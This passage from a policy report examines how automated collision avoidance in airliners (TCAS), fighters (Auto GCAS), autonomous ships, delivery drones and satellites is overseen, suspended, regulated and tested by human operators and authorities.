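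The limit dates from a time when TCAS could not tell whether another aircraft was in the air or on the ground. Without the limit, landing aircraft would have received advisories about aircraft waiting beside the runway. Newer transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, so the limit could be lowered, but nobody changed it.

With advisories suppressed, avoidance depended on the pilots seeing each other's aircraft. The helicopter's instructor pilot twice said he had the airliner in sight, but he had not positively identified it. About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the airliner. One of the helicopter's pilots pressed the radio switch for 0.8 seconds at that moment, so the crew never heard those words. The airliner's crew saw the helicopter about one second before impact.

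The NTSB lists the limits of the alerting systems as a contributing factor. Its statement of probable cause begins with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route close to a runway approach, the FAA's failure to review the route and act on warnings, and the wider system's reliance on pilots seeing each other. TCAS could have prevented the collision, but with better route design the aircraft would not have depended on it.

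Investigators also simulated the accident with newer equipment. ACAS Xa would have given the airliner's crew a traffic alert about eight seconds earlier. With a lower altitude limit, it would also have issued an advisory and cut the risk of a collision by more than 90%. A separate board presentation, NTSB's *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026), reports that the helicopter version, still in development, would have more than halved the risk of a near collision, even with the airliner's existing limits. These figures apply to the circumstances of one accident and don't show how many needless advisories a lower limit would cause at busy airports, where landing pilots have little room to manoeuvre.

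The FAA removed the dangerous section of the helicopter route from its charts in March 2025, and Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* reports that an interim final rule restricted traffic around the airport in January 2026. Both measures separate helicopters from airliners but do not change the advisory limit. Engineers completed the ACAS Xa standard in 2018, and European regulators accepted it in March 2025, but when the NTSB issued its report, no airline was using the system and no rule required it.

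### Auto GCAS

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, prevents fighters from flying into the ground. It has been in service on the F-16 since 2014 and on the F-35 since 2019. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), it uses GPS and a digital map of the terrain to predict when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and starts an automatic recovery at the last instant. On the F-16, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. It then returns control to the pilot.

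A fighter diving at 200 metres per second would lose 400 metres if its pilot took two seconds to approve the recovery, and an unconscious pilot could not approve it at all. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes how an F-16 pilot from an allied country fainted during a training manoeuvre and the automatic system recovered the aircraft. Defence Blog notes that a conscious pilot can override the system.

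The designers of the ground collision avoidance system (GCAS) gave it three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions with the ground. The FAA VAIL project's *GCAS introduction* explains that if the system can't establish that the danger is real or that acting would help, it does nothing. Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots often fly low and dive deliberately, and they would switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

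Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, gives the highest published count in its undated page *Auto GCAS*, which credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, probably from an earlier date. It also says that 75% of F-16 fatalities come from flying an intact aircraft into the ground and that the system can prevent 98% of these. These percentages imply that the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 fatalities.

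The FAA VAIL project says the F-16 has had no accidents of this kind since the system came into use, but that claim needs checking against Air Force accident reports. Saves are easier to count than failures, and the count of saves doesn't show how often the system pulled up needlessly or did nothing when it should have acted. A wrong GPS position or an error in the terrain map could cause either kind of failure. Test crews still evaluate fixes for problems that come up in service, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

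### What carries over to satellites

Auto GCAS is the closer model for a satellite avoiding debris, because neither terrain nor a debris fragment manoeuvres. The operator can therefore let software act alone without agreeing anything with another party. The Auto GCAS designers' priorities also suit such software, except that it must alert the ground team in good time. When Auto GCAS is unsure and does nothing, there is normally still a pilot on board, but a satellite out of contact has nobody to take over.

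TCAS is the better comparison for two working satellites, and operators can apply some of its lessons without special equipment. The Überlingen collision shows the danger of leaving people to choose between two instructions during an emergency. A satellite operator can have the same problem if its ground team and its onboard software each plan a burn, so it should decide beforehand which plan takes priority.

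A TCAS advisory should take priority over a controller's instruction because TCAS has coordinated it with the other aircraft. Satellite software often has no such link to the other satellite, while the ground team may have spoken to the other operator, so satellite operators shouldn't copy the aviation rule and always prefer the machine. Priority should go to the plan that the other operator knows about, whoever made it. If the ground team has claimed a conjunction and published a burn that raises the orbit, the onboard software shouldn't replace it with one that lowers the orbit.

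An equivalent of the reversal in version 7.1 would also be useful for spacecraft. An operator that relies on another to move should check that the promised burn has taken place, and have a backup burn planned in case it hasn't. The two burns need the same kind of gap between them as the operators' turns in time-domain deconfliction.

A satellite operator can also measure how long its staff take to answer an alert at night or at weekends. Many pilots do not respond to TCAS as its designers assumed, and a standing permission that relies on a controller answering within 30 minutes could be just as unrealistic. The altitude limit at Washington is a reason to record why each restriction exists. If an operator reserved short-notice burns for people because screening took eight hours, it should reconsider that restriction when a new service can screen a burn in a minute.

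Automatic coordination is much harder to transfer from aircraft to satellites. It depends on compulsory equipment, compatible software, unique addresses and one international rule for pilots and controllers. Improving the software of a single satellite fleet can't create these conditions.

The TCAS method would also be harder to apply in orbit, even if every operator adopted it. Michalski and Drozdowski recorded no encounter in which an aircraft had to avoid more than one other at once, but a satellite's burn often creates a conjunction with a third object, so sending two satellites in opposite directions may not be enough. A satellite also stays on its new path until it burns again, whereas an aircraft can return to its assigned altitude when the danger has passed, usually within a minute or so, and the controller then takes over again.

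## Keeping someone in command of ships and drones with nobody aboard

An airliner's pilots can refuse an instruction from TCAS or take over from the autopilot. An uncrewed cargo ship or delivery drone has nobody aboard to override its automation, so any human control depends on a radio link. Shipping regulators want a named person to command the ship, even from an office ashore. The proposed American rule for drones relies more on planning flights to keep them apart and on drones avoiding other aircraft automatically.

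### What the collision regulations leave to judgement

Ships follow the international collision regulations of 1972, known as COLREG. When two engine-driven ships in sight of each other are on crossing courses and might collide, the one with the other on its starboard (right) side must give way. It must act early, make a change large enough for the other ship to notice, and avoid crossing ahead if it can. The other ship, called the stand-on vessel, must keep its course and speed so that the first can plan around it.

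The stand-on ship's duty to keep its course and speed weakens as the ships get closer. Once it becomes clear that the give-way ship isn't taking appropriate action, the stand-on ship may manoeuvre. When the give-way ship can no longer prevent a collision by itself, the stand-on ship must act. The regulations include this backup for ships, but satellite operators have to negotiate their own.

COLREG gives no distance or time for any of these stages. A loaded tanker needs far more room to turn than a small ferry, so a single figure would not suit both. The regulations require good seamanship and allow a ship to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger, for instance when a third vessel blocks the normal turn.

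Software needs numerical rules for decisions that an officer makes by judgement. Suppose an autonomous ship is heading north and a tanker is heading west, both at 15 knots, and they will collide in 12 minutes. The autonomous ship has the tanker on its starboard side and must give way. If it turns 30 degrees to starboard at once, it will pass about 1.1 nautical miles behind the tanker. If it waits six minutes, the same turn gives only half that distance. By then the tanker's officer may also have decided that the autonomous ship won't act and started to turn. A programmer who chooses the later time to avoid needless turns has to consider how officers on other ships will interpret the wait.

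### A master for every ship

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first code for autonomous cargo ships in 2026. The code took effect on 1 July and is voluntary, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026). The IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* gives 2030 as the target for adopting a mandatory version and 2032 for bringing it into force. Several delegations called those dates unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. In the meantime, governments are supposed to collect experience with the voluntary code, but the committee ran out of time to decide how and postponed the question to its December 2026 session.

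Under IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, autonomous ships have no privileges over conventional ones and should comply with COLREG. The Code divides the work among three parties.

| Holder | Before the voyage | During an encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Master | Approves the voyage plan | Remains responsible and has the means to intervene |
| Remote operators | Become familiar with the ship and train for emergencies | Supervise the system, check its decisions and take over if necessary |
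| Autonomous navigation system | Confirms that it has received the plan and can carry it out | Assesses the risk and changes course or speed in accordance with COLREG |

The master is always a human being, who may work from a remote operations centre but should be aboard if other people are. Several masters can take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at any moment. A new master needs enough time to understand the situation before taking over.

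The navigation system may not change the voyage plan without the master's approval, but the Code calls only for an alert when circumstances force the ship off its plan. On this reading, the ship can turn to avoid another ship without anyone's consent, and people ashore can override it. The override should work immediately, be simple to operate and not depend on the system it controls. Only one location may control the ship at a time, which guards against two centres sending it different orders.

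Under the Code, operators should also always be able and prepared to take over without risk to the task. This is difficult for someone who supervises several ships. Suppose one master commands several ships, and each has one encounter an hour that needs five minutes of the master's attention. With two ships, the second would need attention during about 8% of the first ship's encounters. With six, at least one of the other five would need it about 35% of the time. The Code sets no limit on how many ships one master may command and leaves that to the approval process. Each ship needs its own document on minimum staffing, and adding a second ship to a centre may reopen the original approval.

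Governments also disagreed about the remote centre. The Code lets the country whose flag a ship flies treat the centre as part of the ship's bridge, so that the usual rules on keeping watch can apply to people ashore. The committee's report records an objection that this should wait for operational experience, but the committee kept the provision. It also decided that separate rules on which of the master's duties someone else may perform weren't needed yet. An operator should still settle which duties those are, because someone else has to take over while the master sleeps.

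Trials could show whether remote command works, but only if their published results include how often ships met other vessels and how often humans intervened. Japan told the committee about the second stage of its MEGURI 2040 project, which uses four vessels and two remote centres, but IMO's report gives no number of encounters or interventions. The reasons for the interventions matter as much as the number. If operators took over ten times in 500 encounters because they preferred a wider berth, the software might need only a larger margin, but if they took over ten times because it had failed to detect a fishing boat, that would be a reason to stop the trial.

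### A ship loses its link during an encounter

Under the Code, the connection should keep its full capacity after any single failure. If it fails anyway, the ship may have to enter a fallback state, a predefined condition for when it can no longer stay within its approved operating limits. The Code doesn't prescribe one response for all ships, so a designer could have the ship stop, anchor or continue at low speed, provided this doesn't create an intolerable risk.

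In the next hypothetical case, the autonomous ship is again heading north at 15 knots. A ferry is approaching from its port side, heading east at the same speed, so this time the ferry has to give way.

1. Twelve minutes before the ships would collide, the main link and its backup both fail. The master is still responsible but can no longer intervene.
2. The software checks the ship's operating limits. If they require contact with the centre in these waters, it must enter a fallback state. Otherwise it may continue.
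3. The ship tries to notify the operators that it is entering a fallback state, as the Code asks, but it has no link to do so. The operators learn of the failure only from their own equipment.
4. The ferry turns 30 degrees to starboard, which would take it about 1.1 nautical miles behind the autonomous ship.
5. The ship's fallback response is to slow down. If its speed dropped to 5 knots at once, the two would pass only about 150 m apart unless the ferry's officer noticed and acted again.

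Slowing down here breaks the stand-on ship's duty to keep its speed, even though slowing seems cautious. In the earlier encounter with the tanker, where the autonomous ship had to give way, slowing down would have left about 1.9 nautical miles between the ships. A real ship would slow more gradually in both cases, but the designer still can't choose a safe response without knowing which ship has to give way.

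It would be safer for the software to finish the encounter under COLREG and slow down only once the other ship was clear. A lost link does not affect the ship's own radar, so the software can usually do this. It may not be able to finish the encounter if a fire or power failure has damaged the navigation system as well. The Code allows several fallback states, and this is a good reason to have at least two.

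COLREG also lets a ship that cannot manoeuvre as the rules require, because of an exceptional circumstance, display two red lights at night or two black balls by day. Most other vessels must then keep out of its way. This status is a poor fit for an autonomous ship without a link. Whether such a ship qualifies is debatable, since its software can still steer. If all such ships claimed the status, they would gain a privilege over conventional ships that they don't have under the Code.

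### Drones that carry out the manoeuvre themselves

ACAS Xu, for larger drones, and ACAS sXu, for small ones, are related to the airliner system ACAS Xa. Xa gives pilots only vertical instructions, but the drone versions can also recommend turns, which helps aircraft that climb slowly. Their designers intended the drone to be able to start the manoeuvre automatically, although with Xu a remote pilot may respond instead.

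A remote pilot takes longer to respond than a pilot in the cockpit because the warning has to travel to the ground and the command has to travel back. In the previous section's example of a late climb, waiting ten seconds instead of one reduced separation by about 225 feet. If the link has failed, a remote pilot can't respond to the warning at all, so an operator that uses manual response should have the drone switch to automatic response when it loses contact.

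### The American rule for flights beyond the operator's sight

In the United States, a pilot or a chain of observers normally has to keep a commercial drone in view. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that most longer flights need an individual waiver under the current rules, Part 107. The FAA's proposed Part 108 would make such flights routine.

The final rule is late. The FAA published its proposal on 7 August 2025, and Congress gave it 16 months to issue the final version. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* gives the deadline as 7 December 2026 and reports that the final rule has been with the White House's regulatory reviewers since 10 July. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) noted at the time that its content was not public. A Transportation Department official quoted in FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for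 speedy rules* said the final rule would closely resemble what was already public, so the proposal is the best guide available.

*New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*, published by Inside Unmanned Systems, describes a proposed rule under which drones would fly at or below 400 feet, within FAA-approved boundaries, and take off from designated sites with controlled access. Responsibility would lie mainly with the operating company. A flight coordinator would oversee the drones in the air but, because they would be highly automated, would give simple commands, such as an order to land, instead of steering by hand. Before takeoff, third-party traffic services would compare planned routes to keep the drones apart.

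The coordinator therefore has less to do than a ship's master. This makes sense for a company with hundreds of small drones that carry nobody. It also means the coordinator may know little about any one encounter when it begins.

Most of the controversy concerns crewed aircraft. Ray (2026), in *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule*, explains that drones would normally have the right of way over crewed aircraft. A drone would have to yield, however, to a crewed aircraft that is broadcasting its position, taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, flying in the controlled airspace around busier airports, or flying over the most densely populated areas. According to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*, more than half of the comments on the proposal dealt with right of way. The FAA reopened the subject for comment for two weeks in January 2026.

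The proposal is based on the idea that a drone can easily avoid an aircraft whose broadcasts it receives. An aircraft that broadcasts nothing is much harder to detect, so its pilot would have to avoid the drone. But a small drone is also hard for the pilot to see. Portable transmitters for older aircraft would help both sides, and the FAA asked for comments on them. AVweb also reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

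### A drone loses its link

Suppose a delivery drone is flying out at 25 metres per second when its link fails. Another company's drone is following two minutes behind on the same route. The traffic service approved both flights because the gap between them would stay at 3,000 metres.

Many drones return to their base when they lose contact. If this one turns back along its route, the two drones will approach each other at 50 metres per second and meet in one minute. If it continues to its destination, the distance between them remains. The service's advance separation fails in the first case because it covered the planned flight but not what the drone does when it loses contact. A drone that has to return needs a separate route back, and the service should check both routes before take-off.

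Suppose a helicopter flies head-on towards the first drone at 60 metres per second, also at 300 feet. The outcome depends on whether the helicopter broadcasts its position.

If it does, and the drone picks up the signal at 5 km, they are about 59 seconds apart. The drone can receive the broadcast without a link to the ground. It can descend 200 feet in 24 seconds at a modest 500 feet per minute, and the coordinator learns about the descent later.

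If the helicopter isn't broadcasting its position and none of the exceptions applies, its pilot has to give way. A pilot who first spots the drone at 500 m has about six seconds. The five-second reaction time used in TCAS would leave about one second for the manoeuvre. Restoring the link would hardly help, because a coordinator beyond sight of the drone can't see the helicopter either. An observer under the current rules might have seen or heard it. The drone needs a camera, radar or microphones that can detect such aircraft, or a route that avoids places where they fly low.

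### What a responsible person adds

While the link is working, the ship's arrangement handles unforeseen situations better. A master can call the ferry by radio, learn that its steering has failed and take a course that no programmer had considered. The drone coordinator has fewer options and probably less time. The ship's arrangement also costs much more, and a company can afford an attentive, qualified mariner for a cargo ship but not for every parcel delivery.

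Once the link fails, both vehicles depend on decisions that people made earlier. Because the master remains responsible, investigators have someone to question and the master has a reason to examine the fallback plan before departure, but the master can't steer the ship while the link is down. A mission like Swarm is normally in this situation, since it is out of contact for most of the day. The person in command should therefore approve the lost-link response as carefully as the voyage or flight plan.

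Other traffic also needs to know what that response will be. A drone's traffic service can pass the lost-link route to nearby operators, much as a satellite operator publishes its satellite's predicted positions. The ferry's officer had no comparable information and had to infer from radar that the other ship was slowing down. Ships already broadcast their identity, position and speed by radio, and an autonomous ship could add a message that it had lost its link and was about to slow down. With that message, the ferry in the example could have made a larger turn from the start.

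## Ending a system's permission and restoring it

A ship or satellite that loses its link keeps whatever permission it had when contact ended. Sometimes a system's permission has to end, for example after a satellite makes a burn that nobody can explain. The software, the operator or an outside authority can end it, and they differ mainly in how fast they can act and how much information they have about the fault.

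| How permission ends | Typical trigger | Who may act | How fast | What the satellite does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-suspension | Old or conflicting data, or a thruster that pushes too hard or too little | Onboard software | Seconds to minutes | Cancels burns that have not started, coasts and reports at the next contact |
| Operator shutdown | An unexplained burn, a faulty software update or a complaint from another operator | A named person on duty | At the next radio contact | Coasts or follows commands from the ground |
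| Restriction or revocation | A breach of the licence or repeated failures | The licensing authority | Usually weeks or months | Follows whatever plan the order leaves the operator free to carry out |

### When software should suspend itself

After each burn, the software can compare the change in speed it ordered with the change its navigation data show. If it ordered 4 mm/s and measures 8 mm/s, either the thruster or the measurement is wrong, and it has no sound basis for planning another burn.

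Bad data about other objects are a more common problem. The FCC requires SpaceX to report every "outage" of its collision avoidance, including any case where a satellite's manoeuvring fails to reduce the collision risk to its target level. The July 2026 report lists 22 such events in six months, or about one for every 9,400 avoidance manoeuvres.

| Cause given by SpaceX | Events |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent radar tracking of the other object | 12 |
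| Newly launched satellites without adequate screening or predictions | 5 |
| Outage of the military's data-sharing website | 3 |
| Poor or missing ephemeris from a manoeuvring satellite | 2 |

SpaceX attributes none of these events to its own thrusters or software. Five of the 12 tracking failures involved one object, RBSP A, which has an elongated orbit and long booms.

In most of these cases the bad data concerned one object. A satellite that gave up its whole permission would also have stopped avoiding every object with good tracking. The suspension should therefore cover only the burns that the fault affects. If the tracking of one object is inconsistent, the software should refer that conjunction to people and keep its permission for the rest. If conjunction messages stop arriving, it should stop routine burns, which need fresh screening, but continue to avoid the objects it already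 knows about. Only a fault in the thrusters or the satellite's own navigation justifies stopping every burn.

### Why switching avoidance off can raise the risk

If an operator switched off only the avoidance part of software like Starlink's, the routine orbit corrections would continue with nobody checking them for collision risk. Iridium 33 made its last routine burns in 2009 under similar conditions. A shutdown must therefore stop routine burns before avoidance or at the same time.

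A satellite that coasts is still exposed to every conjunction it would have avoided. Starlink satellites make about 1,140 avoidance manoeuvres a day. SpaceX doesn't publish the average collision probability in those cases, but if it were 1 in 100,000, a day without avoidance across the fleet would carry a 1.1% chance of a collision. Faulty software would be equally dangerous only if about 1% of its burns each left a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision. An operator that finds a fault affecting one burn in 1,000 should therefore probably leave the system running while preparing a fix.

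Other operators may also be relying on the system. If an operator claims a conjunction and then shuts its system down without telling anyone, both satellites may stay on course. Hejduk and colleagues suggest that an operator with an outage should change its response to "refused" so that the other operator can plan a burn. This works only if somebody at the operator with the outage remembers to do it. The shared hub could make the change automatically when an operator misses several expected updates.

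### Fallbacks for one satellite and for a fleet

For a single satellite, the safest fallback is usually to stop all burns and publish the resulting path with a realistic covariance. SpaceX likewise urges operators to pause manoeuvres if they cannot guarantee safe operations. In low orbit, air drag keeps changing the path, so the operator has to keep updating the ephemeris during the suspension. People on the ground check the conjunctions and command any avoidance burn.

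Neighbours also need to know what the satellite can still do. The 2025 draft of ISO's *Space systems — Identifying, evaluating and avoiding collisions between orbiting objects* (2026) has separate categories for satellites with automated onboard avoidance, satellites that can manoeuvre without it, and satellites that can't manoeuvre at all. Suspending the software moves a satellite from the first category to the second, and its operator can still agree to a burn. After a complete thruster failure, no burn is possible. Starlink-32445 lost its ability to manoeuvre in June 2026 at an altitude of about 460 km, and other operators will have to avoid it until it re-enters, which SpaceX estimates will take nearly ten months.

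Freezing a whole fleet is harder. Controllers could not plan 1,140 burns a day by hand, so the fallback must also be automatic. It could be the previous version of the software, or a simple program on the ground that acts only when the collision probability is above 1 in 10,000. The operator should have it running before switching the main system off. Satellites that are climbing or descending also need a safe altitude to stop at, because a freeze at the wrong moment could leave one at a space station's altitude.

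A shutdown command can't reach a satellite that is out of contact. A kill switch like the one in the Starling trial has the same limit when the software it stops is on board. One remedy is a permission that expires unless the operator renews it, say every 24 hours. But a failure of the ground network would then switch off avoidance on every satellite at once, when people on the ground couldn't take over either. An expired permission should therefore still allow a minimum, such as burns of up to 5 mm/s when the collision probability exceeds 1 in 1,000.

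### Why the military can warn but not order

The organisation that detects a dangerous conjunction usually cannot make an operator move its satellite. In October 2021 SpaceNews reported a speech by Major General DeAnna Burt, whose command at US Space Command included this work. She said that unless the object belonged to the US Defense Department, she could only warn its operator, and "it's their choice what they do". The military had no legal authority to instruct other operators. The 2026 final draft of the ISO standard also makes owners and operators responsible for the response, unless they have agreed otherwise with the warning service.

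There are also practical reasons for this. The squadron that issues the warning doesn't know how much fuel a satellite has, whether a thruster is faulty or which instrument must not face the Sun. Many of the satellites it warns about are foreign.

Burt hoped the Department of Commerce would take over and become an "FAA for space", with authority like air traffic control's. TraCSS has since given the department a faster warning service, but the service does not by itself give anyone the power to order a burn.

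### What the FCC can require

The FCC's power over satellites comes from licensing their radio transmissions. An operator can't lawfully transmit without a licence, so the FCC can attach safety conditions to it. This power doesn't cover the Defense Department's own satellites, which the FCC does not license, according to Breaking Defense's *FCC approves satellite spectrum license streamlining* (2026). It also doesn't cover foreign satellites that never serve the US market.

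Starlink's half-yearly reports show how such conditions can arise. SpaceX's covering letter describes them as voluntary commitments, which the FCC recorded in an order of April 2021 for the first-generation satellites and another of December 2022 for the second. The reports cover:

- conjunctions, avoidance manoeuvres and difficulties in the process
- satellites that SpaceX has removed from service or that have re-entered
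- satellites that failed before the company could dispose of them
- outages of the avoidance system.

The first-generation licence also requires an extra report if three or more disposals fail within a year.

These duties bind only SpaceX because they began as its own offer. SpaceX has an interest in burdening its competitors, but it is right to complain that few other operators have to publish comparable figures. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether 22 outages in six months is good or bad.

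On 22 July 2026, the FCC adopted new general rules in *Space Modernization for the 21st Century*, which replaces the old satellite rules, Part 25, with a new Part 100. Part 100 has a separate subpart on enforcing compliance. Licensees must share their ephemerides, and so must foreign operators with permission to serve the US market. The new sections don't take effect until the White House budget office has reviewed the information they require and the FCC has announced a date. The FCC is also consulting on further rules for ephemeris reporting and orbital debris.

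Part 100 presumes that an application is in the public interest if it complies with the rules, and most licences will last 20 years by default. This makes checks during operation more important. An operator may replace its avoidance software many times during that time, so a condition that described the software at launch would soon be out of date. A better condition would require the operator to give notice whenever it widens the standing permission or changes what happens when the software fails.

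The FCC can also modify or revoke a licence. The Communications Act normally requires at least 30 days' notice, though the FCC can shorten this when life or property is in danger. The procedure suits a pattern of failures better than a single conjunction.

Revoking an operator's licence entirely could create a new danger, because Part 100 forbids transmitting through a space or earth station without authorisation and the operator could no longer lawfully command an avoidance burn. A regulator that loses confidence in an operator's software should restrict the software and leave the command links working. It could forbid further launches, require human approval for large burns or have the operator bring its satellites down, but some form of avoidance must continue until the last satellite has re-entered.

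### What the EU Space Act would add

The European Commission proposed an EU Space Act in June 2025, according to the Council of the European Union's progress report *Regulation on the safety, resilience and sustainability of space activities* (2026). The law firm Hogan Lovells says the Act would replace differing national laws with common rules on authorisation, registration, supervision and orbital safety. Some duties would also apply to foreign operators that sell space data or services to customers in the EU.

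A compromise text from the member states' negotiations would make operators report certain events without delay to an EU collision-avoidance body. The law firm E+H lists these events as changes in whether a satellite is active or can manoeuvre, exceptional operations that affect its orbit, changes to how it will re-enter, and any action taken after a serious conjunction alert. The list includes no duty to obey an order to move.

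A thruster failure would clearly be on that list. A suspension of automatic avoidance might not be, because people could still move the satellite from the ground. The final text should name such suspensions, since a neighbour that expects software to respond within an hour may have to wait until the operator's office opens. The Act might not cover the companies that supply collision warnings at all. Gleiss Lutz, also a law firm, reports that the Council's version excludes them.

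The proposed EU Space Act binds nobody until the Parliament and the member states agree on a text, and it was still far from settled in May 2026. Office of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Update (May 2026)* (2026) quotes the progress report on the open questions, which include the division of responsibilities and the treatment of foreign operators. Every member state was still formally reserving its position. The collision-avoidance rules seem to have a sound legal basis. According to The Journal of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Faces Legal Questions, U.S. Pushback*, the Council's lawyers questioned other parts of the proposal in January but accepted that the EU's powers over its internal market cover these rules. Agence Europe's *Member States note progress on Space Act* reports that the Commissioner for Space, Andrius Kubilius, hoped for agreement in the second half of 2026.

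### Checking afterwards instead of giving orders

Hejduk and colleagues think licensing authorities should audit how operators handled past conjunctions rather than direct operators in real time. Countries apply different rules and are unlikely to accept a single controller. Each authority could inspect the shared record for the satellites it licenses and act against operators that broke their license conditions. It would not matter which satellite had moved, as long as one had moved when necessary and both operators were content with the arrangement. An operator could complain about another to that operator's licensing authority.

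An audit may come after the collision it should have prevented. Hejduk and colleagues reply that a central controller couldn't have prevented the collision either if an operator had refused to move. With a shared record, the other operator can at least see that nobody has taken responsibility, move its own satellite and complain later.

When failures are frequent and each carries a small risk, an audit is also more likely than a collision to reveal them. Suppose an operator has 1,000 conjunctions a year, each with a collision probability of 1 in 10,000, and ignores 50 of them. After six months, an auditor would find about 25 ignored conjunctions, but the chance that any of them had caused a collision would be 0.25%.

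A sudden fault, such as a bad software update, could endanger a fleet within a day, but reports of events can take months to reach the regulator. SpaceX's latest report reached the FCC on 1 July 2026 and covered events as far back as 1 December, seven months earlier. Only the software or the operator can act quickly enough to stop a sudden fault. The regulator can make sure in advance that both are able to act, and require prompt notice when either does.

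Auditors also need a standard to judge against. SpaceNews describes a study by COMSPOC and the Space Data Association in which geostationary operators' risk thresholds ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a billion. In 2021, OneWeb moved a newly launched satellite to avoid a Starlink satellite and claimed that SpaceX had been unable or unwilling to move its own. SpaceX told the FCC that the risk had been below its threshold. Both accounts could be true. An auditor with a full record could establish what each company knew and when, but would still need a rule to decide whether SpaceX should have moved.

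The 2025 draft of the ISO standard would partly establish such a rule. It would require operators of automated onboard avoidance to publish how their system works, share each avoidance plan at least ten hours or ten orbits ahead, and verify that the burn reduced the risk. The notice period needs an exception for late warnings. An auditor who applied the ten-hour rule literally would have to penalise Starlink's avoidance burn of late 2025, which was made at less than five hours' notice, although it probably made both satellites safer.

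### From an unexplained burn to full permission

The satellite in the earlier authority table has a ten-minute radio contact every six hours, and its software may make burns of up to 5 mm/s on its own. Suppose it makes an unplanned burn of 8 mm/s at 05:40. By the next contact, at 09:00, it is about 290 m from its published path. The software had also claimed a conjunction with another working satellite at 15:00 the next day.

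The operator could have written these conditions in advance:

| Step | Condition or action | Deadline | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend | The measured change in speed differs from the ordered one by more than 1 mm/s | At once | Nobody; the software acts |
| Confirm | No plan or log explains the burn | End of the 09:00 contact | Duty controller |
| Warn others | Publish the new path with a wider covariance and change every claim to "refused" | 09:40 | Duty controller |
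| Permit a manual burn | The collision probability exceeds 1 in 1,000 | Last contact before the burn | Mission manager |
| Accept an explanation | Engineers have reproduced the fault and checked similar satellites for it | None | Chief engineer, who must not have written the software |
| Return to asking first | The fix is on board and no serious conjunction is due within 48 hours | None | Mission manager |
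| Restore full permission | The software has produced 20 acceptable plans in a row for real or simulated conjunctions | None | Mission manager and head of safety |

The other operator learns of the refusal more than 29 hours before closest approach, which should give it enough time to plan its own burn. The threshold for a manual burn is ten times the usual one because the thruster may fire too long again.

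One person can end a system's permission, but restoring it takes two people. For a mission with about ten critical conjunctions a year, a needless two-day suspension has only about a 5% chance of overlapping with a critical conjunction, while restoring the permission too early could lead to another unexplained burn. A needless shutdown is much more dangerous in a large fleet. The duty controller should therefore be free to suspend the permission for one satellite, but should need a working fallback before suspending it for the whole fleet.

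The last step depends on a count of plans because a waiting period would prove little. This satellite would have about a two-in-three chance of meeting no critical conjunction over two weeks.

Some suspensions can end without human approval. If the software stopped because its tracking data were too old, it can resume when new data arrive and agree with its other sources. It should never resume without human approval after a thruster fault. If a regulator imposed the restriction, only the regulator can lift it.

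Engineers may never find the cause of the burn, and the conditions must allow for that too. The mission manager and the head of safety could keep the satellite on "ask first" for the rest of its life, or restore a more limited permission, perhaps for burns of up to 2 mm/s, and record the risk they are accepting. They should make that choice by a fixed date, so that the suspension doesn't lapse just because nothing else has gone wrong.

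## Testing the arrangement and keeping records of its decisions

The operator in the last example restores its software's full permission after 20 acceptable plans in a row. Software that produced a bad plan one time in ten would still have a 12% chance of passing. The 20 plans also test only the software, so the operator doesn't learn whether a controller would notice a bad plan and send a stop command that reaches the satellite in time.

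### Four kinds of test

| Test | What happens | Faults it can find | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The software processes data from past conjunctions | Wrong thresholds, errors introduced by an update | New kinds of conjunction; other operators' reactions to a different decision |
| Shadow running | The software plans burns from live data but can't fire the thrusters | Late or missing data, overload, disagreements with staff | Thruster faults; conjunctions that its burns would have caused |
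| Simulation | A computer generates large numbers of conjunctions and human responses | Rare combinations of events | Anything the model leaves out |
| Drill | Someone has to veto a harmless burn or shut the system down | Missed alerts, failed commands, fallbacks that don't work | Rare software faults; mistakes people make only under real pressure |

In a replay, the software must receive each message at the time it originally arrived. A program given Swarm-B's final tracking data from the start would not plan a burn. Its decision would appear correct, but the replay would not have tested the difficult part, which was preparing a burn and cancelling it when the new data came in.

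The choice of past cases matters too. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how the developers of ACAS X replayed more than 100,000 real encounters between aircraft, all of which had triggered TCAS alerts. The replay could therefore reveal needless alerts, but not encounters in which TCAS should have alerted the pilots and didn't.

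Shadow running exposes the software to the delays of real operations. If the staff reject one of its burns, the tester has to reset the software to the satellite's actual path, or its next plan will start from an orbit the satellite never entered. Staff who know the software can't act have little reason to watch it closely, so their performance is a poor guide to how well they would use a veto.

A drill can test the veto directly. The operator could schedule a burn of 1 mm/s when no other object is near, include an obvious error in the plan, and send the alert at 3 a.m. on a Sunday without warning the controller in advance. The operator would then record the time from the alert to confirmation that the satellite has cancelled the burn. If the controller fails to stop the burn, the satellite will drift only about 260 m from its path in a day.

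The operator should mix faulty plans with good ones, because a controller who expects every plan to be faulty can pass the test by stopping them all. A shutdown drill should also include other operators. If the operator's claim on a practice conjunction changes to "refused", someone should telephone the other operator and ask whether it noticed the change.

### Simulating ACAS X and its pilots

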